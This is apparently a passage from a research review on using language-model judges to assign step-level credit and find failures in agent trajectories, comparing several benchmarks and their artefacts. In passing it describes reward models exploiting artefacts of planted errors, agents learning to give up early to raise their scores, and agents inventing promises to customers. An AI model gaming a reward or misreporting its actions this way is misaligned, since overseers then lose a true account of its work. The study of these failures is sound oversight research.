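Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but omits some of what it read, such as its instructions and the messages visible to it at that moment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the agents' outputs alone.

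The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The benchmark records the full input of every step and each system's configuration. A judge that could browse these records found the step labelled as the cause of the failure in 30% of cases. Without the inputs and configuration, it found the step in 17%. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. When the judge received only the outputs, in a single prompt, it found the step in 16% of cases, close to what Zhang and colleagues had measured with the same judge model.

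A team that trains its own agent can usually log these inputs and avoid much of this loss. It can often rerun the agent as well. TraceElephant includes working copies of the three systems, and when a judge could replay a run from the steps it suspected, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, even though replaying a step in principle tests the judge's claim directly. The method replays only single steps that the judge has already proposed, so it cannot find a cause that the judge never suspected.

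Judges also find late mistakes more often than early ones. In Magentic-One's runs, they found 52% of the labelled steps in the last third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan shows few signs of trouble until later steps fail, whereas a late mistake often leaves an error message or a visible contradiction. Credit would be most useful for early decisions, because all later steps depend on them.

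A judge model's activations may also contain information about the failing step that its answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify that step. On the generated teams' logs, prompting Qwen 2.5 7B identified the failing step 14.3% of the time with the best of three strategies, while a probe on the same model identified it 47.6% of the time. The other small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, showed similar gaps.

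To use this information, Zheng's team looked for attention heads that tended to focus on the labelled step. Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use. The team then fed the step those heads selected into the parts of the model that produce the answer. This *grafting* raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the generated teams to 30.2%. It needs no label for the log being judged, but it needs labelled logs to find the right heads. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

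The paper interprets the gap as knowledge that the models fail to express. That may be partly right, but the probe learned from labelled steps, while the prompted model saw no labels. The probe can learn anything that tends to mark a labelled step, including its position or typical wording, so it could outperform the prompted model even if the model did not understand the failure.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes another score that needs no judge. The score compares each token's probability under a model before and after reinforcement learning, and treats an increase as progress. In theory, if the model is fully trained, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is proportional to the advantage. The paper reports that the score's step accuracy on Who&When is close to that of a method trained specifically for failure attribution. Like the probes, the score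 uses information that prompting doesn't elicit.

### What a high score measures

A judge should find a faulty step by checking it against the rest of the log. For example, an agent in a text game might announce that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. The announcement looks correct unless the judge compares the two steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, call this comparison a *cross-step check*. They devised four tests of whether a benchmark score depends on such checks or could come from surface cues that happen to match the labels.

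*Input restriction*, one of these tests, hides most of the log and checks whether the label can still be predicted. Xu and Gao applied it to ALFAgent, a part of Who&When Pro with 311 runs of a text-game agent, each 30 steps long. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, had it score each step without seeing the others, and picked the step with the highest score. This found the planted error in all 311 runs. Three prompted judges that saw the whole log did far worse, with GPT-4.1 scoring 58.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%. On smolagents, another system in the benchmark, the same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs.

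The way researchers plant the errors explains part of this. They add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err, then let the run continue. In ALFAgent, the steps after the mistake contain no written reasoning. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right in 310 of 311 runs, without using the text's content. The error step's wording is a separate cue, and Xu and Gao cannot tell whether it shows that the error was planted or simply states the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to identify it from that step alone.

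Judges may not use a cue just because it is in the data, so the *cue following* test moves the cue and leaves the error where it is. Xu and Gao had a model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps, which extended the reasoning to the end of the log. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had given 361 correct answers at the old stopping point, and none of these moved to the new one. Their overall accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points. When a stock sentence filled the gaps instead, only 1 of 536 such answers from the three judges moved. Rewording the error step also made almost no difference.

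Prompted judges therefore barely use these cues, so most of their 56–59% accuracy must come from something else. They depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning about its decisions. Removing all of it lowered their accuracy by 42 to 46 points, even though the actions and observations remained.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the ALFAgent benchmark's labels, and both scored 99.7–100% on unseen tasks, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When reasoning continued after the error, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 31 to 36. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points on the same text. The new wrong answers were all steps after the error, mostly near the end of the log but rarely the very last step.

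This is a risk for process reward models trained on planted errors, which take much less work to label than natural ones. Such a model can pass a test on new tasks almost perfectly because the test contains the same artefact as the training data. The artefact is missing from the logs of a real agent, which reasons both before and after its mistakes.

### Planted and natural failures

AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, contains planted errors and natural failures, which agents produce on their own. The judge is given a growing part of the log and must detect when a failure has occurred and identify the turn. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier that uses only the current turn. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, or 50.3%.

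GPT-4.1 and the word classifier were mostly right about different failures, however. The *residual accuracy* test measures a judge's accuracy only on cases that the simple predictor gets wrong. GPT-4.1 was right about 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier got wrong, but it was wrong about 46 that the classifier got right, so their overall accuracy was the same.

The fourth test, *aggregation*, recalculates the scores with a different mix of failures or a different measure. On AFTraj, it shows where the tie comes from. The probe in the table is a linear classifier applied to Qwen3-8B's activations.

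| Method | All 163 | Natural failures (55) | Planted errors (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Word classifier, current turn only | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |

The word classifier leads GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on planted errors and trails it by 34.5 points on natural failures. If planted errors make up a share p of the test set, the two methods tie when

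17.6 × p = 34.5 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 66%

That is almost exactly the share in AFTraj. GPT-4.1 would rank ahead on a test set with more natural failures and behind on one with more planted errors. The probe's first place also depends on the mix, because it would fall behind DeepSeek V4 Pro if planted errors made up less than 63% of the test set.

An agent in training produces natural failures, so the natural column is the relevant one. The probe's drop from 77.8% on planted failures to 30.9% on natural ones also supports caution about the probes in Zheng's study, although those used other models and natural failures. But the two columns also differ in task type, because all of AFTraj's coding failures are planted and most of its agentic failures are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures alone, the probe's gap between planted and natural shrinks from 46.9 to 8.5 points, and the sample is too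 small to distinguish that gap from zero.

The choice of measure can also hide the difference between a judge and a trivial rule. In Aegis, the last benchmark in the audit, the judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. The usual measure, micro-F1, combines the share of accused agents that are at fault with the share of faulty agents that the judge accuses. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, compared with only 1.5% for the rule. A measure of judges for credit assignment has to count false accusations in full, because GRPO already blames every agent for a failed attempt, and a judge no better than the rule would add nothing to the outcome reward.

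The audit also affects how to read DeFA's 80.3% on Who&When Pro. DeFA scored 52.7% on Who&When, but much of the difference comes from the benchmark, because a single prompt with the same model scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Pro. Pro also accepts more than one answer for some trajectories. Prompted judges hardly followed the cues in ALFAgent, so DeFA probably did not exploit such cues either, but Xu and Gao did not test this. DeFA's lead over the other methods is more informative than its score, because all of them judged the same trajectories. The 52.7% on Who&When is a better guide to how well such a method works on natural failures.

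### Whether one decisive step exists

A judge can also fail to pick the labeled step because another step is an equally reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that this happens often. Two analysts may blame different steps because they have different correct solutions in mind. One who expects a team to search the web first will object to an early step that writes code, while another may accept that step and blame a later one.

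In's team built MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs by CaptainAgent and Magentic-One teams. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure and explained what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

These figures overstate how much the experts disagree about a single cause. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one would disagree about many steps even if they agreed on the worst mistake. Annotators agreed more often on TraceElephant, where they had to choose one step. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent. Even with that level of agreement, there are many cases in which a judge could agree with one annotator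 and still be counted as wrong.

In and colleagues go further and attribute the poor results on Who&When to the benchmark's requirement of a single answer. They collected three verdicts from each model, ranked the steps by how often they appeared in those verdicts, and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short runs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining verdicts from different model families improved the rankings further.

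This result shows that judges find steps that experts also consider faulty, but it doesn't show that the judges' original answers on Who&When were correct. The ranking measure gives partial credit, and even random rankings get a moderate score on short runs, so its values can't be compared with step accuracy. The high single-prompt results on Who&When Pro are consistent with ambiguity lowering scores, because a planted error leaves less doubt about which step is at fault. They are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that planted errors are easier to see.

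The chosen turn can also depend on the definition of the cause. Who&When labels the earliest error whose correction would have saved the attempt, while TraceElephant labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Under TraceElephant's rule, if a team has an agent that checks facts, the label for an invented fact goes to the checker, because the error is recoverable until the checker lets it pass. In the opera house search, Who&When's rule selects turn 2, where the agent opened the page about Hall. TraceElephant's rule, read strictly, selects turn 5, because the agent could still have looked up Utzon until it answered "1931".

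A team that trains on one of these labels therefore chooses which behaviour to discourage. Training on Who&When's labels discourages the mistake itself, while training on TraceElephant's discourages the failure to notice it. Both may be worth correcting, but a single label can mark only one.

### From a culprit to credit

Even a judge that always found the labelled step would not be measuring credit. Credit compares an action with what the agent usually does at that point, while Who&When compares it with a correct action and assumes that later steps respond properly. Suppose the agent opens Hall's page in every attempt and answers correctly 20% of the time from there. Then Q(s, a) and V(s) are both 0.20, so the click has zero credit, even though it is the decisive error in the failed attempts. The label is more useful than the credit here, because the agent never tries Utzon's page and so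 cannot learn from its own results that the page is better.

The label also doesn't record how much an error lowers the chance of success, so a drop from 90% to 80% can count as much as a drop from 90% to zero.

If a trainer penalised only the step that the judge picks, and the judge was right 50% of the time, half of the penalties would fall on steps other than the labelled one. Some of those steps would also be mistakes, but others would be sound decisions. Averaging over many attempts can help if the judge's errors are scattered, but it does not remove errors that the judge makes consistently. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they rarely found the exact step. However, that result comes from a tally over only a handful of agents.

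Diagnoses of this quality can still improve an agent when given as advice. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's explanations to Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past attempts into written instructions. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. An explanation can be useful even if it points to a step next to the one that caused the failure, but a turn score changes the probability of the exact tokens it is attached to.

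Failure attribution also tests only one verdict per trajectory. A judge gets full marks on the opera house search for naming turn 2, even if it would score the sensible first search low and the repeated lookup in turn 4 high. Every trajectory in these benchmarks failed, so the benchmarks cannot test whether a judge recognises the wasted turns in a successful attempt, where GRPO rewards every token equally.

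## How well do judges score every turn, including those in successful runs?

The best of 20 prompted judges in one benchmark agrees with human experts on about 82% of an agent's steps, compared with roughly 63% for a rule that approves every step. Judges approve too many steps, and they struggle most with exploratory steps and with deciding whether a step made progress.

Even a successful run can contain a long stretch of wasted steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed all its subgoals on a computer desktop but at one point spent 59 steps without progress. A useful judge would score those steps low even though the run succeeded.

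### Three labels and errors that spread

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 trajectories by having five models attempt 200 tasks. The tasks are questions that require searching (HotpotQA and GAIA), sequences of function calls (BFCL) and customer-service conversations (τ²-Bench). The agents succeeded in 472 attempts. Two experts independently gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

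- **+1** for a correct step that moves the task forward
- **0** for a reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error
- **−1** for a wrong or harmful step, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action unchanged

After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. In the opera house search, turn 1 would get +1 and turns 2 to 5 would get −1. This rule prevents the agent from earning a reward for competently looking up the wrong man, but training on these labels would penalise a single mistake four times, even though the turns after the click on Hall have almost no credit.

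The two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.767. They could see suggestions from three language models while labelling, which may have influenced them. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the suggestions caused little bias, though the five-point difference is consistent with some bias.

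| Tasks | Correct steps, successful runs | Incorrect steps, successful runs | Correct steps, failed runs | Incorrect steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.3% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 80.9% | 12.4% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| BFCL | 91.8% | 3.8% | 64.3% | 31.9% |
| τ²-Bench | 89.3% | 8.0% | 47.3% | 48.0% |

By these labels, GRPO wrongly rewards 4–14% of the steps in successful runs and wrongly penalises 26–64% of the steps in failed runs. A judge therefore has more to correct in failed runs than in successful ones, where bad steps are rare and harder to find.

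The share of correct steps is a poor measure of how well an agent performs. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up early on difficult tasks. An agent trained to raise that share could learn to give up early too.

### How the judges did

*Step accuracy* on this benchmark is the share of steps where the judge's label matches the human label. In failure attribution, the same term refers to naming the one labelled step. *First-error accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the judge's first −1 falls on the same step as the experts' first −1. A trajectory also counts as a match if neither the judge nor the experts find an error.

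| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
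| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

A judge that approved every step would score an estimated 63%, based on each kind of run's average length and share of correct steps. Eight of the 20 judges scored below that. On BFCL, where most steps are correct, approving every step would score about 77%, and only Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, both with thinking on, beat that by more than a percentage point. All of these judges are older than the current frontier models, which may do better.

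Finding the first error in a trajectory is harder than judging individual steps, and judges with similar step accuracy can differ much more in how often they find it. On BFCL, thinking raised Gemini's step accuracy from 77.6% to 81.8% and its first-error accuracy from 40.8% to 64.0%. Both measures fall on the longest trajectories.

Fan, Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen more than Gemini. Neutral steps were the hardest for both judges, which usually mistook them for correct ones. Under the prompt, the judge must consider only what was known at the time, but the value of a search may become clear only when the agent later uses or ignores the result.

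The rule about dependent errors can also magnify a judge's mistakes, because one false −1 can spread to the steps after it. The team tested this by having judges pick the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions. With DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode, the chosen attempt was right 64.2% of the time with the rule and 50.9% without it. With thinking off, the rule lowered accuracy slightly, from 52.8% to 49.1%. The percentages fit a set of only 53 questions, so that drop would be two questions.

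### High accuracy with few errors found

Suppose a judge labels 100 turns from successful runs, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. These numbers are invented, but the mix is close to τ²-Bench's.

| | Judge approves | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good turns | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Bad turns | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The judge is right about 90 of the 100 turns (88 good and 2 bad), so its accuracy is 90%. But it finds only two of the ten bad turns, and half of the turns it flags are good. Approving every turn without reading it would also give 90% accuracy.

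Suppose the same judge scores failed runs in which half of the turns are bad. If it still approves 98% of good turns and flags 20% of bad ones, its accuracy falls to 59% solely because the mix of turns has changed. The shares of bad and good turns it flags are therefore more informative to report, because neither depends directly on the mix.

In training, the eight missed turns would keep the reward for the successful outcome and gain the judge's approval as well.

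### False alarms and faults outside the judge's view

A judge that flags nearly every run can also score well if the test contains only faulty runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided this problem by pairing each faulty run with a clean one. The clean runs, 100 in total, came from a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure at a simulated refund desk. Mohammadi then produced 300 runs with one planted fault each, using six types of fault. Each judge had to decide whether a run contained a fault.

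*Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean counterparts it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that cannot tell faulty runs from clean ones scores 0.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, sees only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | 0.83 |
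| Llama 3.1 8B, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama flagged the most faults, but its flags were useless for deciding whether a run had one. It still identified the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could have looked like a good judge on a failure-attribution benchmark.

Four of the six fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible. The judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the clean counterparts just as often because their text was identical, so it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. Its flag rate varied with the kind of reply. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds but none of the 50 in which the agent passed on a request because the refund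 period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

A careless cut to the log can cause the same problem for turn scores.

When the 14B judge could see every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. In 125 of the 200 faulty runs, the agent still reached the right refund or referral, so a reward based on that result would have missed the fault. A judge can therefore find bad turns in successful runs, at least when it has a written procedure to check them against.

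The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. When it saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, its discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it missed most cases where the agent called the wrong tool.

Even the step-checking judge was poor at checking the reply itself. One type of fault adds an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim that the agent has cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log. The judge flagged an invented voucher in all eight cases, but it flagged the other three kinds of promise in only 1 of 42 cases. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence but accepted it.

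Real mistakes were also harder to catch than planted ones. Mohammadi let Qwen 2.5 14B control the agent for 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The sample is small and the same model was both agent and judge, but several failure attribution methods also did better on planted errors than on natural ones.

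### Completion is easier to judge than progress

OSWorld-Pro is a benchmark of 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 67,264 human labels on agents' runs. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

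The judges read a whole run, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, in one request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. The table gives their results at maximum reasoning effort. Sol is the largest model and Luna the smallest. The human row compares the labels that two people independently gave the same runs.

| Judge | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Made progress | Completed |
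|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. A judge that misses the rarer answer therefore scores badly even if most of its answers are right. Annotators called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would be right about 85% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 46.

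Sol labeled the subgoal infeasible in only 5.1% of cases with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it did so in 9.7%, which is closer to the human rate. Reasoning did improve Sol's judgments of progress, raising its score from 69.5 to 74.7.

"Made progress" is the closest of the four labels to a turn score, and even the best judge scores about 19 points below a second human on that label. Wang and colleagues suspect the question is partly subjective, since a single step might add a function and introduce a bug. Subjectivity can explain only some of the gap, because the two humans agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.869.

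Judges were much better at deciding whether the agent ever completed a subgoal. Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, compared with 95.6% for a second human. A trainer could reward completed subgoals more safely than individual steps, but still wouldn't know which steps towards a subgoal deserved the reward.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can choose the correct next action in a run. The judge sees the run's history, the available tools and two possible actions, one correct and one wrong but plausible, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In some of the nearly 1,000 cases, the wrong action is a model's departure from a known solution. In others, it is the first mistake in a failed run, which a language model located and corrected. Three models then checked the labels, and people reviewed some of the cases on which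 the models disagreed. The models agreed with human judgement on 96% of a random sample of 100 checked cases.

The team also trained its own process reward models from Qwen3-4B, using cases from two of the four task sets, BFCL and ToolSandbox. The supervised version learned to imitate the right answers, while the GRPO version received a reward for each correct choice.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
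|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The GRPO model has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL, on which it had trained. Both large prompted models did better on GTA and ToolTalk, which were new to it. GRPO training still greatly improved the small model, even on those two, whereas supervised training made it much worse on GTA. Four existing reward models for mathematics or web browsing averaged only 49–53%.

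Strangely, the prompted judges did worse than guessing on BFCL, even though GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had themselves helped check the labels. One BFCL case suggests a reason. The agent has to copy some files, but the copy tool accepts only names in the current directory, so the agent should change directory first. A prompted judge may prefer the action that looks more direct, while a trained model can learn such rules from examples. Errors in the labels could also contribute.

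A poor judge can also make an agent worse. When Li and colleagues used the judges to choose among eight candidates, judges with less than 50% accuracy on the benchmark often lowered the agent's performance.

Training on human step labels helped on AgentProcessBench too. A model trained on 800 of its trajectories improved from 55.3% to 74.6% step accuracy on the other 200. The best prompted judge scored higher, at 81.6%, but on the full benchmark rather than those 200 trajectories.

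### Comparing instead of scoring

Judges may also be better at choosing between two options than at giving each a number. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* tested this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Two Gemini 3.5 judges read 2,046 written descriptions, each covering a lander's run from some point to its end. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs directly and ranked whole groups. The correct order came from the *reward-to-go*, the reward each lander collected from that point on, with later rewards discounted. A tie counted as half right.

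| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking the group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

The comparisons covered a smaller sample of pairs, and on that sample they beat scoring by 8.2 points with Flash-Lite and 9.9 points with Flash. When the two landers' rewards were nearly equal, every method was close to chance.

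Flash is the stronger model and ranked more accurately than Flash-Lite, but it scored less accurately. The paper attributes this to Flash's scores bunching at the extremes. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% in its rankings. But Flash-Lite's scores tied in 47% of pairs, almost as often, so ties explain little of the difference between the judges. Among pairs that didn't tie, Flash was right about 61% of the time and Flash-Lite about 63%.

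Ranking could suit GRPO, which already collects a group of attempts at each task, and a judge can rank the whole group in one request. After the first turn, however, the attempts are usually in different states, so an attempt may rank higher because of its earlier turns, even if its latest action was poor.

The hand-written reward explains many of the judges' apparent errors on pairs where one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs. The simulator gave no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, but the judges' instructions required only that the lander come to rest on the pad.

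## Does accuracy fall as trajectories and turns get longer?

Judges are less accurate on long trajectories than on short ones in almost every benchmark that reports results by length. Accuracy drops partly because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from, and probably also because longer trajectories come from harder tasks.

"Length" can mean the number of turns in a run, the amount of text the judge reads at once, or the length of the turn it is scoring. An agent that clicks fifty times produces more turns but less text than one that opens three long reports.

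### Accuracy by number of turns

Fan, Chen and colleagues tested their judges separately on the longest quarter of runs in each AgentProcessBench task set. Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Accuracy generally fell less for frontier models than for small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell a lot with thinking off but stayed fairly stable with thinking on.

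First-error accuracy would fall faster even if the judge were equally good at every step, because the judge has to approve every step before the error. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps and catches 70% of first errors when it reaches them. If its mistakes are independent, it correctly identifies the first error in 0.98² × 0.70 = 67% of runs where that error is at step 3, and in 0.98¹⁴ × 0.70 = 53% of runs where it is at step 15.

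Accuracy falls more steeply on *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 693 runs by seven kinds of agent. Of these runs, 443 end in a plausible but wrong answer, which the paper calls a hallucination. The judge must name the step that led to the wrong answer, under the same definition as in Who&When. Three judges averaged 29.9% on runs of up to five steps and 11.4% on runs of at least eleven. GPT-5, one of the three, fell from 40.3% to 23.9%, so the other two must have averaged only about 5% on the long runs.

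Zhang and colleagues divided the 58 Magentic-One logs in Who&When into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. All three prompting methods became less accurate at naming the step where the error occurred as the logs got longer, and all were close to 0% in the longest group. Accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less. Deng and colleagues did much better on long logs with newer models and a more elaborate method, DeFA, but its accuracy still dropped from 45.8% on logs of 11–32 steps to 17.2% on logs of 33–130.

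### Correcting for lucky guesses

None of these figures allows for guessing. If a run has T steps and exactly one is right, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/T, which is 20% for five steps and 1% for a hundred. A standard correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

This correction works only if every run has exactly one correct answer and the judge always names a step. Who&When's labels and prompts roughly meet these conditions, so it applies to DeFA's results on Who&When.

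| Steps in the log | DeFA's accuracy | Random guess | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | about 62% | about 19% | about 0.53 |
| 11–32 | 45.8% | 3–9% | 0.40–0.44 |
| 33–130 | 17.2% | 1–3% | 0.15–0.17 |

(The 62% is an estimate. The percentages for the longer groups fit 11 of 24 and 5 of 29 logs, and the rest follows from DeFA's 52.7% over all 184.)

The correction removes little of DeFA's decline on the longest logs. It also shows that DeFA's 17.2% accuracy on those logs is far above chance, even though guessing achieves 19% on the short logs. That accuracy is based on five correct answers out of 29, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 35%.

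AgentHallu needs a different correction because its judges may also answer that a run contains no hallucination, which counts as a miss if the run contains one. Liu, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 8.7% for random guessing. A judge would score about the same if it tossed a coin to decide whether a run contained an error and, if so, picked one of the run's T steps at random. This method finds the right step with probability 1/(2T).

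| | Up to 5 steps | At least 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Corrected, chance = 1/T | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Corrected, chance = 1/(2T) | 0.16 to 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.10 |

The ranges cover every possible mix of run lengths within a group, given that AgentHallu's runs have 3 to 43 steps. If the guessing rate is 1/T, the two ranges overlap, so guessing could explain the whole decline. If it is 1/(2T), which fits the benchmark's scoring better, corrected accuracy still falls by at least a third.

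Other benchmarks depart from the simple case in other ways:

- AgentProcessBench asks for one of three labels at each step, so the chance of guessing a label depends on how common each label is, not on T. Its first-error measure also counts runs without errors.
- Who&When Pro accepts several answers for some runs, so guessing succeeds more often than 1/T.
- *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a set of 1,140 long failed runs, counts a missing or out-of-range step number as an error. A judge that often gives such answers can therefore score below 1/T.

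Even where the simple formula applies, 1/T may be too low a baseline, because labels are not spread evenly over a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares judges with rules that use only a step's position. One test uses TRAIL, a set of 143 real agent runs of about 32 steps each. On the runs that answer research questions, always picking the middle step is right 10% of the time, about three times as often as a random guess. A GPT-4o judge given each step's name, status and attributes never picked the labelled step. It came within two steps in 18% of runs, but a random guess in a 32-step run would do so about 15% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and was given little of each step, so newer judges given the full text might do considerably better.

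Correcting for chance helps when comparing a judge's ability on logs of different lengths, but raw accuracy still determines how often training would penalise the labelled step. On the longest logs, about five in six of DeFA's verdicts would penalise a different step.

### Longer runs are often harder runs

Longer runs also tend to be harder and to fail more often. In AgentProcessBench, 52 of the 59 GAIA runs with at least eight steps failed (88%), compared with 67% of all 250 GAIA runs. Failed runs contain far fewer correct steps, and judges approve too many steps, so judges would be less accurate on these runs even if length itself had no effect.

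We can estimate the size of this effect for a judge that approves everything. On GAIA, it would score about 38% over all runs and 34% on the long ones, assuming that correct steps are equally common in short and long failures. That difference of about four points is roughly equal to the smallest drop that Fan, Chen and colleagues measured. On BFCL, where an attempt ends as soon as the agent stops calling tools, successful runs are longer than failed ones, so the judge would score higher on long runs.

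*WorldBench* (2026) tested nine models on multilingual tasks, with 1,600 runs each. The agents' success also generally fell as runs got longer, especially beyond the usual length of a successful run, and weaker models more often produced long runs that never reached a valid final state. Such a run may contain several serious mistakes, and even a careful reader may then struggle to tell which one caused it to fail.

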